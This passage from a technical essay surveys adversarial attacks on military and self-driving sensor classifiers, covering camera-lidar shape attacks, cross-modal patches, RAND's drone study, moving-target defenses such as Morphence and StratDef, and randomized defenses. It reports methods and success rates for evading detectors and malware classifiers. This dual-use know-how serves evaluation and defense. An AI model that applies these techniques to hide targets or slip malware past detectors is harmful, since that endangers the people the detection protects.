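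Flare makers responded with decoys that burn on contact with air and match an aircraft's spectrum more closely. These are usually dimmer, and their brightness changes with altitude and speed. Some seekers treat a sudden rise in brightness as a sign of a flare, so other decoys brighten slowly. As of 2012, no fielded warning system could tell a crew which type of missile was approaching, so the best response was to release a varied mix of decoys together and in sequence. White notes that aircraft then have to carry more decoys, which adds weight and takes up space. Variety among seekers thus increased the burden on aircraft, even though each seeker could eventually be beaten.

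### Either sensor or both

An ordinary camera records reflected light, a thermal camera records emitted heat, and radar records echoes, which are strongest from metal and from surfaces that meet at right angles. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so it maps an object's shape. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, point out that stickers and paint barely affect lidar because they don't change an object's shape. An attacker could fool each sensor separately, for example with paint for the camera and a laser aimed at the lidar, but this costs more and requires precise timing.

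How much a second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two sensors' answers. Suppose an attacker's methods make a camera miss a truck 80% of the time and a radar miss it 30% of the time, and that the failures are independent. Suppose also that a decoy passes for a truck at the same rates, 80% on the camera and 30% on the radar.

| Rule for reporting a truck | Real truck goes unreported | Decoy gets reported |
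|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 80% | 80% |
| Either sensor is enough | 24% | 86% |
| Both sensors must agree | 86% | 24% |

Adding a radar and requiring both sensors to agree makes the truck easier to hide than from the camera alone. Accepting either sensor's report makes decoys more effective and adds ordinary false alarms. If each sensor independently reports a truck in 5% of empty scenes, the either-sensor rule does so in nearly 10%. The designer therefore has to know whether the enemy is more likely to hide real targets or use decoys. Requiring the right reading in both bands suits a seeker facing flares, because flares are decoys.

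If the two sensors' failures are correlated, as the ensemble members' failures were, the second sensor helps less. In the most correlated case, the 24% in the table rises to 30%. An attacker who designs one object to fool both sensors can succeed much more often than these figures indicate.

### A network that merges the sensors

Engineers can also use a neural network to combine the sensors' data. Cao and colleagues distinguish late fusion, which works on each sensor's final answer, from early fusion, which merges the sensors' intermediate results inside a network. Early fusion can be more accurate because the network can use details that the final answers leave out. Late fusion with fixed rules is easier to debug, and engineers can replace one sensor's network without retraining the rest. Two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, used fixed rules when Cao's team tested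 them.

A merged network can come to rely on one sensor because the sensors rarely disagree in the training data. Suppose the network adds three times the camera's evidence to the lidar's, and an ordinary truck gives +1 on each sensor. The total is 4, and anything above zero means "truck". If paint changes the camera's evidence to −1, the total falls to −2 and the network misses the truck, even though the lidar still detects it clearly.

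Giving more weight to the sensor that is harder to fool may not be a sufficient defense. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) tested this by attacking only the camera in camera-and-lidar detectors for self-driving cars, where the camera usually matters less because the lidar supplies most of the three-dimensional information. For networks that respond mainly to the object itself, the attack placed an optimized patch on the target vehicle, and in the paper's example the fused detector missed that vehicle.

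The linear example shows how this can happen. If the lidar has three times the camera's weight, changing the camera's evidence from +1 to −1 still leaves a total of 2, and the network detects the truck. But a patch computed against the network can push an internal value far outside its normal range. If the camera's evidence falls to −5, the total is −2 and the network misses the truck. Limiting each sensor's contribution to its normal range would restore the total to 2. The limit could also cause gradient masking, which a tester would have to check for.

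### A traffic cone that two sensors miss

Cao and colleagues attacked both sensors at once by changing an object's shape. Moving a point on its surface changes where the lidar's pulses land and how the surface looks to a camera. They moved each surface point on digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car by up to 2 centimeters in each of three directions. They chose these shifts by following the gradient through simulations of both sensors, which required a smooth approximation of the step in which the lidar software groups points into cells.

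They assumed a white-box attacker and tested four pairings of camera and lidar networks from Apollo and Autoware.AI. Each test inserted the object into 100 recorded road scenes, 7 meters ahead of the car, a distance at which the networks had always detected the unaltered version. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have detected it.

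The attack succeeded in every scene with the altered cone and bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes with the toy car. With the limit on changes reduced from 2 centimeters to half a centimeter, the cone attack still succeeded 76% of the time. Random changes about as large as those in the 2-centimeter attack succeeded only 8% of the time, and a search that didn't use gradients succeeded 9% of the time, although it tried twice as many shapes. Fooling both sensors therefore took considerable engineering, but the attacker has to build the simulations only once.

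The team used an expectation attack, which averages over positions, to keep the cone hidden as the car approached. This raised the success rate from about 80% to 96% at distances of 5 to 35 meters. Toy cars designed against one pairing of networks also fooled the other pairings about 75% of the time. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one.

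The physical evidence is more limited. On a real road, a vehicle's lidar network detected a 75-centimeter printed cube in only one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box. The team then lost access to the vehicle, so this test never included a camera. The team instead tested both sensors together on a model road, using a phone camera, a smaller lidar and a cone printed at about one-seventh scale. Both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and the ordinary cone at only one. Those positions represented distances of 3 to 3.5 meters, where an ordinary cone was easiest to detect. But a car traveling at 25 miles per hour needs 7 meters to brake, so the distances that matter most for a crash were tested only digitally.

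Cao and colleagues avoided objects as large as cars because such objects are much harder to print and place. A truck crew could bolt on molded panels, though it can't reshape an engine block by 2 centimeters. The panels would have to work at the longer range from which a drone first sees the truck.

### One patch for light and heat

A printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera usually has no effect on a thermal camera, because the ink has the same temperature everywhere. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, avoided this problem by optimizing the patch's outline, which shows up on both cameras. Their search balances the scores from both detectors so that the patch doesn't fool one at the expense of the other. They report success rates of 73% and 69%, and say the patch also worked on real objects at various angles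 and distances.

A companion paper, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), restricts the search to compact, smooth outlines, which are easier to make. It acknowledges that combining visible and infrared sensors had worked against earlier patches, which targeted only one of them. The second sensor made attacks harder, but researchers soon found a single object that fooled both.

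Reliability may still be a problem for the attacker. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) reports that earlier patches of this kind did not work reliably under changing conditions. Its own design is a cold patch pasted onto a poster with an irregular colored pattern. The cold patch presumably works only while it stays colder than its surroundings, whereas paint needs no such upkeep.

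### RAND's case for diversity

The strongest argument for military sensor diversity comes from a RAND Corporation study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). In its scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy asset using aerial cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted communications. The enemy wants to hide the asset but can change only physical objects and its own signals, not the data inside American computers.

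The RAND team drove a Jeep through foliage and desert while a drone filmed it from as high as 400 feet. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the three detection networks. In digital tests, patches cut detection almost to zero. Printed patches worked much less well. At about 100 feet they could make a network mark the Jeep as two objects instead of one, but above that height they had no effect because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team concluded that hiding something from a high-flying aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field.

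That conclusion doesn't extend to an attack drone, which flies close enough to see the pattern clearly. The study also argues that a patch that works in 99% of video frames would still give the target away every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. This assumes, according to a footnote, that errors are uncorrelated between frames, but a painted truck looks almost the same from one frame to the next, so the errors probably come in long runs.

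For radar, the team simulated placing foot-wide metal corner reflectors on vehicles. This cut the detector's score for finding and identifying vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100, but retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56. Zhang and colleagues at RAND add that reflectors make an area more conspicuous, which could prompt the defender to send a camera for a closer look.

The RAND researchers did not test the three sensors together. They argue for fusion because a printed patch would not fool a radar or a system that listens to radios. That is plausible, and Cao and colleagues' altered shapes would not stop a truck's radio from transmitting either. But the report also says that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor, although the attack on camera and lidar had appeared a year earlier.

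The RAND team warns against simple majority voting, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car had lidar, radar and a camera, and two of the three failed to identify a woman walking her bicycle across the road, even though nobody was trying to fool them. In the last 5.6 seconds, the system reclassified her at least six times. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the system could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The team recommends tracking each object continuously and matching new detections to it even when the label changes. Uber made a similar change, and US accident investigators reported that it would have prevented the collision.

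### Weight, alignment and decoys

Extra sensors add weight to a small drone and use more power, and their data must line up. If a camera and a lidar point one degree apart, their positions for an object 500 meters away differ by almost 9 meters, about the length of a truck. The either-sensor rule might then report two trucks, and a rule that requires agreement might report none. Timing errors also cause mismatches, since a truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour travels 1.7 meters in a tenth of a second. A seeker that uses one detector for both bands avoids most of these problems, but a camera and a radar can't share a detector.

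Some sensors also reveal the weapon. White notes that a radar must illuminate its target, which can warn the target and show what type of radar is tracking it. Cameras and heat sensors only receive signals, so adding radar to a camera-guided drone could warn a truck crew.

The system also needs a plan for losing a sensor, since darkness can blind an ordinary camera and an enemy can jam a radar. In the earlier example, the either-sensor rule missed the truck 24% of the time. If the crew jams the radar and the drone relies on its camera alone, that rises to 80%. A network trained only on complete data from both sensors could do worse. Jamming is one of many attacks on single sensors. *SoK* (2026), a review of security research on self-driving vehicles, cites work on removing objects from a lidar's view and treats multi-sensor fusion as an emerging threat.

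An attacker with access to the computer can bypass the sensors. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that hacking the AI part of a system is often more practical for such an attacker than an adversarial attack. Extra sensors give no protection if the attacker can change the report after the system has combined the sensor data.

Decoys may be harder to defend against than camouflage. To hide a truck from several sensors, the crew has to suppress its heat and radar echo and disguise its appearance. White says suppressing an aircraft's signature has limits and can rarely prevent detection by itself. A decoy only has to add signals. Painted panels, a heater and a few corner reflectors could plausibly imitate a truck to a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar, and the RAND team describes reflectors as cheap and portable. The team left deception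 for future work but acknowledged that enough false alarms could overwhelm the people who check detections and eventually force them to ignore the system.

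## Replacing the model at intervals

An army may retrain a classifier to recognize a disguise that the enemy has begun to use, which is ordinary maintenance. It may also replace a classifier that still works, so that whatever the enemy learned from the old one goes out of date. This is a moving-target defense, and it helps only if the new model fails on different inputs from the old one.

### Learning the enemy's new tricks

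Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, describe the contest in terms of the time and effort an attacker needs to defeat a model and the time the defender needs to notice the attack and fix the model. They say that raising the attacker's effort is like thickening the walls of a vault, and that shortening the defender's response time is like installing an alarm.

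Sethi and colleagues argue that making a classifier hard to fool can conflict with keeping attacks detectable. A strict spam filter that accepts only mail closely resembling legitimate mail is hard to fool. But a spammer who does fool it has learned to imitate legitimate mail in every feature the filter measures, so the defender can't easily find the attacks or retrain the filter to catch them. A filter that uses fewer features is easier to fool, but the spam that gets through still looks odd in the features it ignored. Sethi and colleagues therefore propose hiding which features matter from the attacker, so that later attacks stay detectable. A military might apply this by flying drones that classify from the camera alone and checking the recordings with a thermal classifier kept at the base.

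Attacks on a military classifier are harder to notice than attacks on an office spam filter. Users complain when spam reaches them, but a drone that overlooks a truck records an empty field. The defender needs other evidence of the miss, such as a second sensor, a captured vehicle or a photograph of trucks in unusual paint.

Retraining can counter a trick that the defender knows about, as it did with the corner reflectors in RAND's radar simulation. But the simulation covered only one round, and an enemy that saw its reflectors stop working would try something else.

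### What a new model inherits

A retrained model usually starts from the old model's weights and learns from mostly the same images. Even a model trained from scratch learns many of the same cues, because they are in the data.

The more an attack changes an image, the more the new model must differ from the old one to resist it, as a linear example shows. Suppose a truck's image lies 0.8 from the decision boundaries of both models, and the attacker moves it a distance B straight toward the old boundary. If the angle between the two models' weak directions is θ, the same move brings the image only B cos θ closer to the new boundary. With B = 1, the old attack fools the new model only if θ is below about 37 degrees. With B = 4, it works up to about 78 degrees.

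Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, measured how well attacks transfer between models that share a parent. They added random noise to a network's weights to make several copies and retrained each copy, either on the same images or on its own shifted and rotated versions of them. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled one copy and also fooled another:

| Images and attack | Same training images | Different versions of the images |
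|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one-step attack | 88% | 80% |
| Handwritten digits, score-based attack | 52% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, one-step attack | 95% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, score-based attack | 84% | 78% |

Varying the training images helped, but on CIFAR-10 most attacks still carried over. Far fewer carried over when Song and colleagues tested a similar scheme, but their attacks made only the smallest change that would work. Amich and Eshete let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit if values run from 0 to 1. The linear example predicts that attacks making larger changes will carry over more often.

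### Morphence, a pool that expires

Amich and Eshete built a defense, also called Morphence, around such copies:

1. Add random noise to every weight of a trained base network, and repeat this to make ten different copies.
2. Retrain each copy on its own version of the training images until it is nearly as accurate as the base. If it does not recover, start again with less noise.
3. Train some of the copies, eight or nine of the ten for CIFAR-10, on attack images as well.
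4. Run all ten on each incoming image and return the answer of the most confident copy.
5. After a set number of queries, discard the pool and switch to another one prepared in advance.

They tested the defense with five pools of ten copies, replacing the pool after every 1,000 images. To measure the effect of replacement, they prepared score-based attacks against the first pool and tried the successful ones on the other four. About 13% still worked on handwritten digits, but about 79% did on CIFAR-10.

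These are CIFAR-10 accuracies for the version with nine hardened copies. The last two columns show an upgraded version, from Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*:

| Attack | One hardened network | Morphence | Morphence 2.0, lenient | Morphence 2.0, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 82.7% | 83.3% | 79.4% |
| One-step | 36.6% | 38.8% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Smallest change that works | 1.3% | 40.9% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
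| Score-based queries | 59.1% | 62.8% | 70.1% | 75.1% |
| PGD | 14.5% | 10.3% | 28.2% | 52.0% |

Morphence classified ordinary images almost as well as the undefended base network, which scored 83.6%. Its large gain over a single hardened network against the smallest-change attack is much less convincing, because Morphence faced a transferred attack while the hardened network evidently faced a direct one. The researchers computed the one-step, smallest-change and PGD attacks on the base network, not on Morphence's pool. Smallest-change attacks rarely transfer to another network, yet this one cut the hardened network's accuracy to 1.3%, so the researchers evidently computed it on that network itself.

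PGD exposed a flaw in the rule for choosing a copy. Suppose nine hardened copies classify an image as a truck with 70% confidence, and the one ordinary copy classifies it as a frog with 99% confidence. Morphence returns "frog". An attacker therefore needs to fool only one copy, as long as that copy's confidence is very high, and it is easy to make ordinary networks misclassify images with high confidence. Amich and colleagues found that Morphence handed almost all the PGD images to ordinary copies. Its accuracy fell to 10%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

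Morphence 2.0 puts a detector in front of the pool. The detector measures how far an image lies from the training data and sends unusual images to the hardened copies. The lenient setting counts an image as unusual if it lies farther out than 95% of a sample of ordinary images, and the strict setting lowers the threshold to 90%. The hardened copies received 44% of the PGD images under the lenient setting and all of them under the strict one. The strict setting also sent more ordinary images to the hardened copies, which are less accurate on them.

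None of the tests includes an attacker who knows about the detector, so the 52% is accuracy against someone who didn't know the defense. An attacker who did know could add the detector's distance to the quantity that PGD minimizes and look for an image that is misclassified while staying below the threshold. A smaller perturbation budget would also make the altered images harder to tell from ordinary ones.

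An attacker who does know it can also anticipate the replacement. Amich and Eshete point out that nobody can reproduce the exact pool, because the noise is random. But an attacker with the base network and the training images can make similar pools and attack them together, as with Song and colleagues' scheme. The attacker can then test the result on a few pools left out of the attack to see whether it is likely to work on the defender's next one.

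### How often a defender can replace a pool

Amich and Eshete also give a rule for the number of queries each pool should answer. If K pools are waiting, a pool answers Q queries at T_q seconds each, and making a new pool takes T_n seconds, they require

K × Q × T_q > T_n

so that a new pool is ready before the stock runs out. Suppose that a pool takes ten hours to make, an answer takes a tenth of a second, queries arrive continuously and five pools are waiting. Then Q must be more than 72,000, and each pool serves for two hours.

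A defender can't keep replacing models faster than it makes them. At that pace, the five pools are used up after ten hours, and by then the defender has made only one more. From then on, each pool has to stay in use for ten hours, or 360,000 queries, unless the defender makes several at once. The published tests didn't face this problem because they used five pools made beforehand.

### Malware writers, who do adapt

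Antivirus companies have faced adaptive opponents for decades, so malware is a better test of moving target defenses than photographs. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four such defenses on Android and Windows programs: Morphence, the game-based MTDeep, Song and colleagues' scheme (under the name DeepMTD) and their own StratDef. Each program is represented as a list of features, such as the libraries it uses, and the attacker can add or remove features only in ways that should keep the malware working.

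The transfer attack trains four kinds of substitute model, alters a malicious program until it fools at least three of them, and then tries it on the real system. The highest success rates were about 96% on the two Android datasets and 42% on Windows, where the attacker could add features but not remove them. These rates count only programs that had already fooled at least three of the substitute models, so they overstate how much malware would get through.

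One query attack on malware detectors copies features from harmless programs into the malware, one at a time, until the system classifies it as harmless. It needed fewer than 100 queries against most of the defenses on Android and fewer than 150 on Windows. An attacker who knew which features are most common among harmless programs, and added those first, needed fewer still. A Morphence pool that expires after 1,000 queries allows about ten such attacks.

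Rashid and Such could also detect when the pool changed. They sent the same program to a Morphence system 10,000 times and tracked the answer. It was different from query 3,000 to 5,000 and again from 7,000 to 8,000, and they concluded that the system replaced its models after about every 1,000 queries. If so, roughly seven of the ten pools gave the same answer for this program, so replacing the models often did not change the answer.

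One recommendation is to replace models on a fixed schedule or at random times, rather than after a set number of queries, because users control how many queries they send. An attacker could stay below the limit and keep attacking the same models, or send a thousand junk queries to force the replacement of a pool of models it can't fool.

Two of the four defenses barely changed in use. DeepMTD makes new models only when the system is idle, and its answers hardly varied. The best mixed strategy that MTDeep's optimizer found was always to use the same model. A program that got past DeepMTD, MTDeep or Morphence one time got past the same defense on all 100 repeat attempts. Against StratDef, under the query attack, about 54% of repeat attempts succeeded on Windows and on the newer Android dataset, but 100% succeeded on the older Android dataset.

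StratDef (Rashid and Such, 2022) draws a model at random for each program, with odds that depend on the threat, instead of replacing its models at intervals. It scores many candidates, including neural networks, decision trees, random forests and support vector machines, some of them hardened, and keeps the best or the most varied set. Against the strongest attacker Rashid and Such modeled, it classified 52.6% of programs correctly on Android and 100% on Windows. Heavy adversarial training of a single model reached more than 50% on Android and more than 90% on Windows, so most of StratDef's strength apparently came from its hardened members.

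The designers also used the same collections of altered programs to set StratDef's odds and to test it, which biases the test in its favor. In a separate test with attacks StratDef had not been prepared for, at most 19% of altered Android programs got through. The same two researchers' 2023 evaluation found that StratDef and Morphence did better than the other moving-target defenses, but both often failed against the query attack guided by feature frequencies. The researchers credit the better results to mixing model families and recommend that moving-target defenses do more of it. They also note that neither defense can detect an attack under way.

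### Changing the model for every image

A defender who keeps shortening the interval eventually changes the model for every image. Some defenses do this by adjusting the network's weights or internal values as each image arrives, and others by first "purifying" the image with a search of its own. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine of them with attacks suited to each design. These are four of the results, for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

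| What the defense does to each image | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy Croce's team measured | Same network without the defense | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its features through an equation solver | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Purifies it with the help of other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Purifies it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
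| Purifies it using a self-supervised task | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |

All nine teams had overestimated their defense. Four of the defenses made an already hardened network less robust, and none did significantly better than the best fixed networks. The third row shows an improvement over an undefended network, but a hardened network scores higher with one pass.

The equation solver's reported score came from a testing mistake. Its designers' tests included attacks transferred from the hardened network it was built on, but their attack software returned the original image whenever it failed to fool that network, so most of the "attack" images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues instead maximized the hardened network's error on every image, whether or not this fooled it, and then transferred the results. Accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%. An army that checks whether last month's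 attacks beat this month's model should prepare the attacks as Croce and colleagues did, or the new model will look safer than it is.

### Who is ahead, and for how long

Suppose the defender replaces its model every T days, and the attacker needs a days after each replacement to find an attack that works. If no old attack works on a new model, the attacker has a working attack for a fraction 1 − a/T of the time. With a = 10 and T = 30, that is two thirds.

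If a share s of the old attacks still works on each new model, the attacker's average success rate rises to

1 − (1 − s) × a/T

as long as T is at least a. This assumes that a new attack always works once it is ready. The table uses a = 10 days and Morphence's measured values of s:

| Days between replacements | No old attack works | 13% still work (digits) | 79% still work (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
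| 90 | 89% | 90% | 98% |
| 30 | 67% | 71% | 93% |
| 15 | 33% | 42% | 86% |
| 10 | 0% | 13% | 79% |

With the CIFAR-10 value, replacing the model nine times as often lowers the attacker's success only from 98% to 79%, and replacing it more often than every ten days brings no further reduction. A defender in that position would do better to spend the effort on making each model different from the last, for example by training on data from another sensor. The values of s come from small images and one kind of attack, so they may not hold for drone video.

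The calculation is different when the defender retrains only in response to a new trick. If the attacker needs a days to find each trick and the defender needs r days to notice it, retrain and deploy, the attacker has a working trick for r/(a + r) of the time. With a = 10 and r = 30, that fraction is three quarters, and cutting r to 5 reduces it to one third. An attacker who keeps several tricks in reserve brings a close to zero and has a working one almost all the time.

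Armed forces have reason to work on r. The US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, run Project AMMO to speed up updates to the models that underwater drones use to recognize targets. The F-35 fighter depends on mission data files to help it identify radars and other threats in a region, and specialists have to revise the files as those threats change. In either case, training is only part of the delay, because the defender also has to notice the change, collect and label examples, retest the new version and load it onto every unit, including drones in storage, which keep the old model until someone updates them.

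After each replacement, an enemy who needs white-box access must recover a unit with the new model, compute a pattern and repaint its trucks. Frequent replacement helps most against this kind of enemy, if few drones come down intact and repainting is slow. It does little against cheap physical tricks that don't depend on the details of one network. The people who propped plastic sheeting around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia can move it in an afternoon, and a new version of the drone's software would still have to recognize a propane tank.

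## What randomness costs in testing and predictability

An army that frequently replaces its classifier also has to test frequently. If it picks a model at random for each image, it can't know in advance what any single answer will be. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should avoid randomness wherever they can, because it helps an attacker who can keep trying and makes a weak defense harder to expose. Two of them, Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini, had helped break many of the defenses described earlier.

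### Trying the same input again

The attacker in their study submits one input repeatedly until the system gets it wrong. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, only a sign of whether the last try worked. If a randomized classifier labels the input correctly with probability p on each draw, and the draws are independent, it is right on all N tries with probability p^N. At p = 0.95, it is right on all 20 of 20 tries with probability 0.36, and the attacker has a better than even chance of causing an error by the 14th try.

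If the defender makes one draw before deployment and keeps it, the classifier still has a 95% chance of being right on that input, however often the attacker tries. Lucas and colleagues call the difference the "nag factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

Researchers tested randomized smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture, splitting the answers into groups of n, and counting each group's majority as one answer. Accuracy fell as the number of tries rose when each answer used fresh noise, but not when every answer used the same noise. Fresh noise did worse even with groups of 100, the number Cohen and colleagues used for quick answers.

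Voting limits the problem to images the network is unsure about. If the network classifies 60% of an image's noisy copies correctly, the right answer fails to win a majority in a vote of 100 copies about 2.7% of the time, and the chance of at least one failure in 20 tries is about 42%. A vote of 1,000 would make this risk negligible. A system that picks one network at random for each image has no vote to make its answers more consistent.

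Repeated draws help whichever side needs only one favorable draw, and that can be the defender. Suppose a drone films a painted truck at 30 frames a second, draws a new model for each frame and detects the truck on only 5% of draws. It has a 79% chance of detecting the truck at least once within a second. But if the same drone labels a school bus as a military truck on 1% of draws, it has a 95% chance of making that mistake at least once in ten seconds of video. A fixed classifier tends to give the same answer from one frame to the next, whether that answer is right or wrong.

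The designer can require several detections in a row, or draw one model at random and keep it for the whole encounter with an object. Keeping one model avoids the repeated tries that come with redrawing, and the enemy is still unsure which model the drone will use.

### One truck or a whole column

Lucas and colleagues assume that the attacker can easily try many times and needs only one success. A bomber trying to get one car past a checkpoint needs only one success but can't easily try again. A commander moving a supply column needs most of the trucks to arrive, so one success isn't enough.

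Suppose 20 trucks carry the same pattern and each meets a different drone. The defender can draw a model separately for each truck, or draw one model and use it for all 20. The table gives the chance that at least one truck gets through undetected, and the chance that at least 15 do.

| Share of draws the pattern fools | At least 1, separate draws | At least 1, one draw for all | At least 15, separate draws | At least 15, one draw for all |
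|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 5% | almost 0 | 5% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The average number of trucks that get through is the same either way (1, 10 or 16). Separate draws only make the outcome less variable, which hurts an attacker who needs an unusually large number of trucks to get through and helps one who needs just one. In the last row the pattern fools most of the models, so separate draws no longer protect against the column of trucks.

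The table overstates the benefit of the single draw because it assumes the attacker can't find out which model the defender drew. If the attacker recovers a drone with that model and prepares a pattern against it, the whole column may pass. In that case the fixed model is worse for the defender.

### The same defenses with fixed noise

Lucas and colleagues also asked how much of a randomized defense's strength comes from the randomness. They took three defenses, made a version of each that reuses the same noise, and attacked both versions with PGD on CIFAR-10.

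For smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies. The team concluded that the benefit comes from averaging the network's answers on slightly altered copies of the image, whether or not the attacker can predict the noise. The second defense adds noise to an image and then shifts it toward what the network scores as typical of its training data. Its fixed and random versions performed almost identically.

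The third, DiffPure, is a diffusion-based purifier. It adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to clean it before classification. These are the accuracies under attack:

| Noise patterns the purifier cycles through | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 88% |
| Fresh noise every time | 88% |

Lucas and colleagues read this as evidence that cleaning the image provides most of the protection, since a single pattern keeps 67 of the 88 points. But the purifier changed patterns from one run to the next, so the recovery at three patterns may have occurred because each step of the attack followed a direction that the next pattern made useless. An attacker who knew the three patterns could run all of them at every step and average the results, as with DRIFT's four filters. The 83% and 88% figures may therefore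 show how easily changing noise disrupts PGD.

Smoothing's certificate does not hold if the attacker knows the noise in advance. Lucas and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the noise did no better in practice than one who did not, and they suggested studying this further.

### When the attacker knows the noise

Two years later, Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, got a much larger drop from a similar experiment. They split a purifier's measured robustness into two parts:

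robustness with random noise = robustness with fixed noise + randomness residual

The first part is the accuracy that remains when the attacker prepares the image against the exact noise the defender will use. The second is any additional accuracy that comes from the attacker not knowing that noise.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, fresh noise | 71.9% | 63.7% |
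| Expectation attack, fresh noise | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Same noise in attack and test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

Under the ordinary attack, the residual is 48 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on ImageNet, and the expectation attack removes only a small part of it. Liu and Wei measured how closely attacks line up by the cosine of the angle between them, with 1 meaning identical directions. Two attacks prepared under different noise scored 0.08. The expectation attack scored 0.17 against the attack that knew the noise, so averaging helped, but those two attacks still pointed in very different directions.

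Liu and Wei call the residual gradient masking and the first part the genuine robustness. That understates the robustness of a system that draws fresh noise for every image, since its attacker doesn't know the draw. The true accuracy of such a system is probably between the last two rows. Liu and Wei predict that an attack averaging over many more draws would do better than theirs. The lower number matters to a military user as an estimate of the accuracy that would remain if the enemy could predict the noise, for example because engineers loaded the same random seed (the number from which software generates its noise) into every drone and the enemy recovered one of the drones.

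The two studies disagree about where most of the protection comes from. With a single noise pattern, the purifier kept 76% of the random version's accuracy in Lucas and colleagues' test and 33% in Liu and Wei's test on CIFAR-10. This may be because Lucas and colleagues treated the starting noise as the purifier's only random part, while Liu and Wei also fixed the noise that the diffusion model adds at each cleaning step. If the earlier test left that later noise random, its "fixed" version still confused the attack. The settings also differed, since the DiffPure paper had reported about 71% on CIFAR-10, not 88%. Liu and Wei cite later evaluations of the same purifier at about 46%, and one with controlled noise at 16.8%.

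Their explanation for the part that survives is useful to testers. With fixed noise, the purifier pulls nearby images closer together. In one measurement, a neighborhood of altered images with a radius of 1.00 shrank to 0.24, which leaves less room for an alteration to reach the decision boundary. The more a purifier shrinks the neighborhood, the more robust it is:

| Version of the purifier | Remaining share of the distance | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
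|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise at every step | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Noise only while cleaning | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| No noise while cleaning | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Liu and Wei made the predictions from the shrinkage and from the size of the change needed to fool the classifier without the purifier. Finding these two quantities doesn't require an attack through the purifier, so gradient masking in the purifier can't distort them. In one case the predictions were six points too high, so they can be used to check an attack's results but not to replace the attack.

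### Searching a slice of the input space

Fixed defenses also allow a test that doesn't depend on gradients at all. Lucas and colleagues would ideally try every altered image within the budget, but a CIFAR-10 picture can change in 3,072 directions. Their "subspace grid-sweep" searches a small slice:

1. Pick between one and six directions at right angles to one another.
2. Lay an evenly spaced grid over the part of that slice within the budget, and classify every point on it.
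3. Classify the same number of random points in the slice.
4. Run PGD, confined to the same slice, from one, ten and twenty starting points.
5. Compare the lists of images for which each method found an adversarial example.

If the grid finds examples that PGD misses, the defense is probably hiding its gradients. The team tried the test on an undefended network and on k-winners-take-all, a deterministic defense that Tramèr and colleagues had already broken. K-winners-take-all keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. The figures are shares of the vulnerable images found by at least one of the methods.

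| Network | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

The gap widened with more directions. In six-dimensional slices, the grid found every known vulnerable image and PGD with 20 starts found 83%.

Testing a deterministic classifier on a six-dimensional grid with nine positions per direction takes up to 531,441 runs per image, one for each point. If the answer changed between random draws, the tester would have to repeat every point, and 100 repeats would bring the total to as many as 53 million runs per image. Randomness also weakens attacks that rely only on the model's answers, and testers often use these attacks to check for gradient masking.

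The sweep can show that PGD is failing but not that a defense is sound, because six directions out of 3,072 leave almost all of the space unsearched, and nine positions per direction can miss a small region of failures. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defense also publish a deterministic version for evaluators to attack, which a military buyer could require by contract.

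### Replacing random draws with a fixed vote

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* gives a theorem for making such a version. The defender picks t random draws in advance, classifies every image with all of them, and reports the majority answer. The theorem holds even if the attacker knows all the draws.

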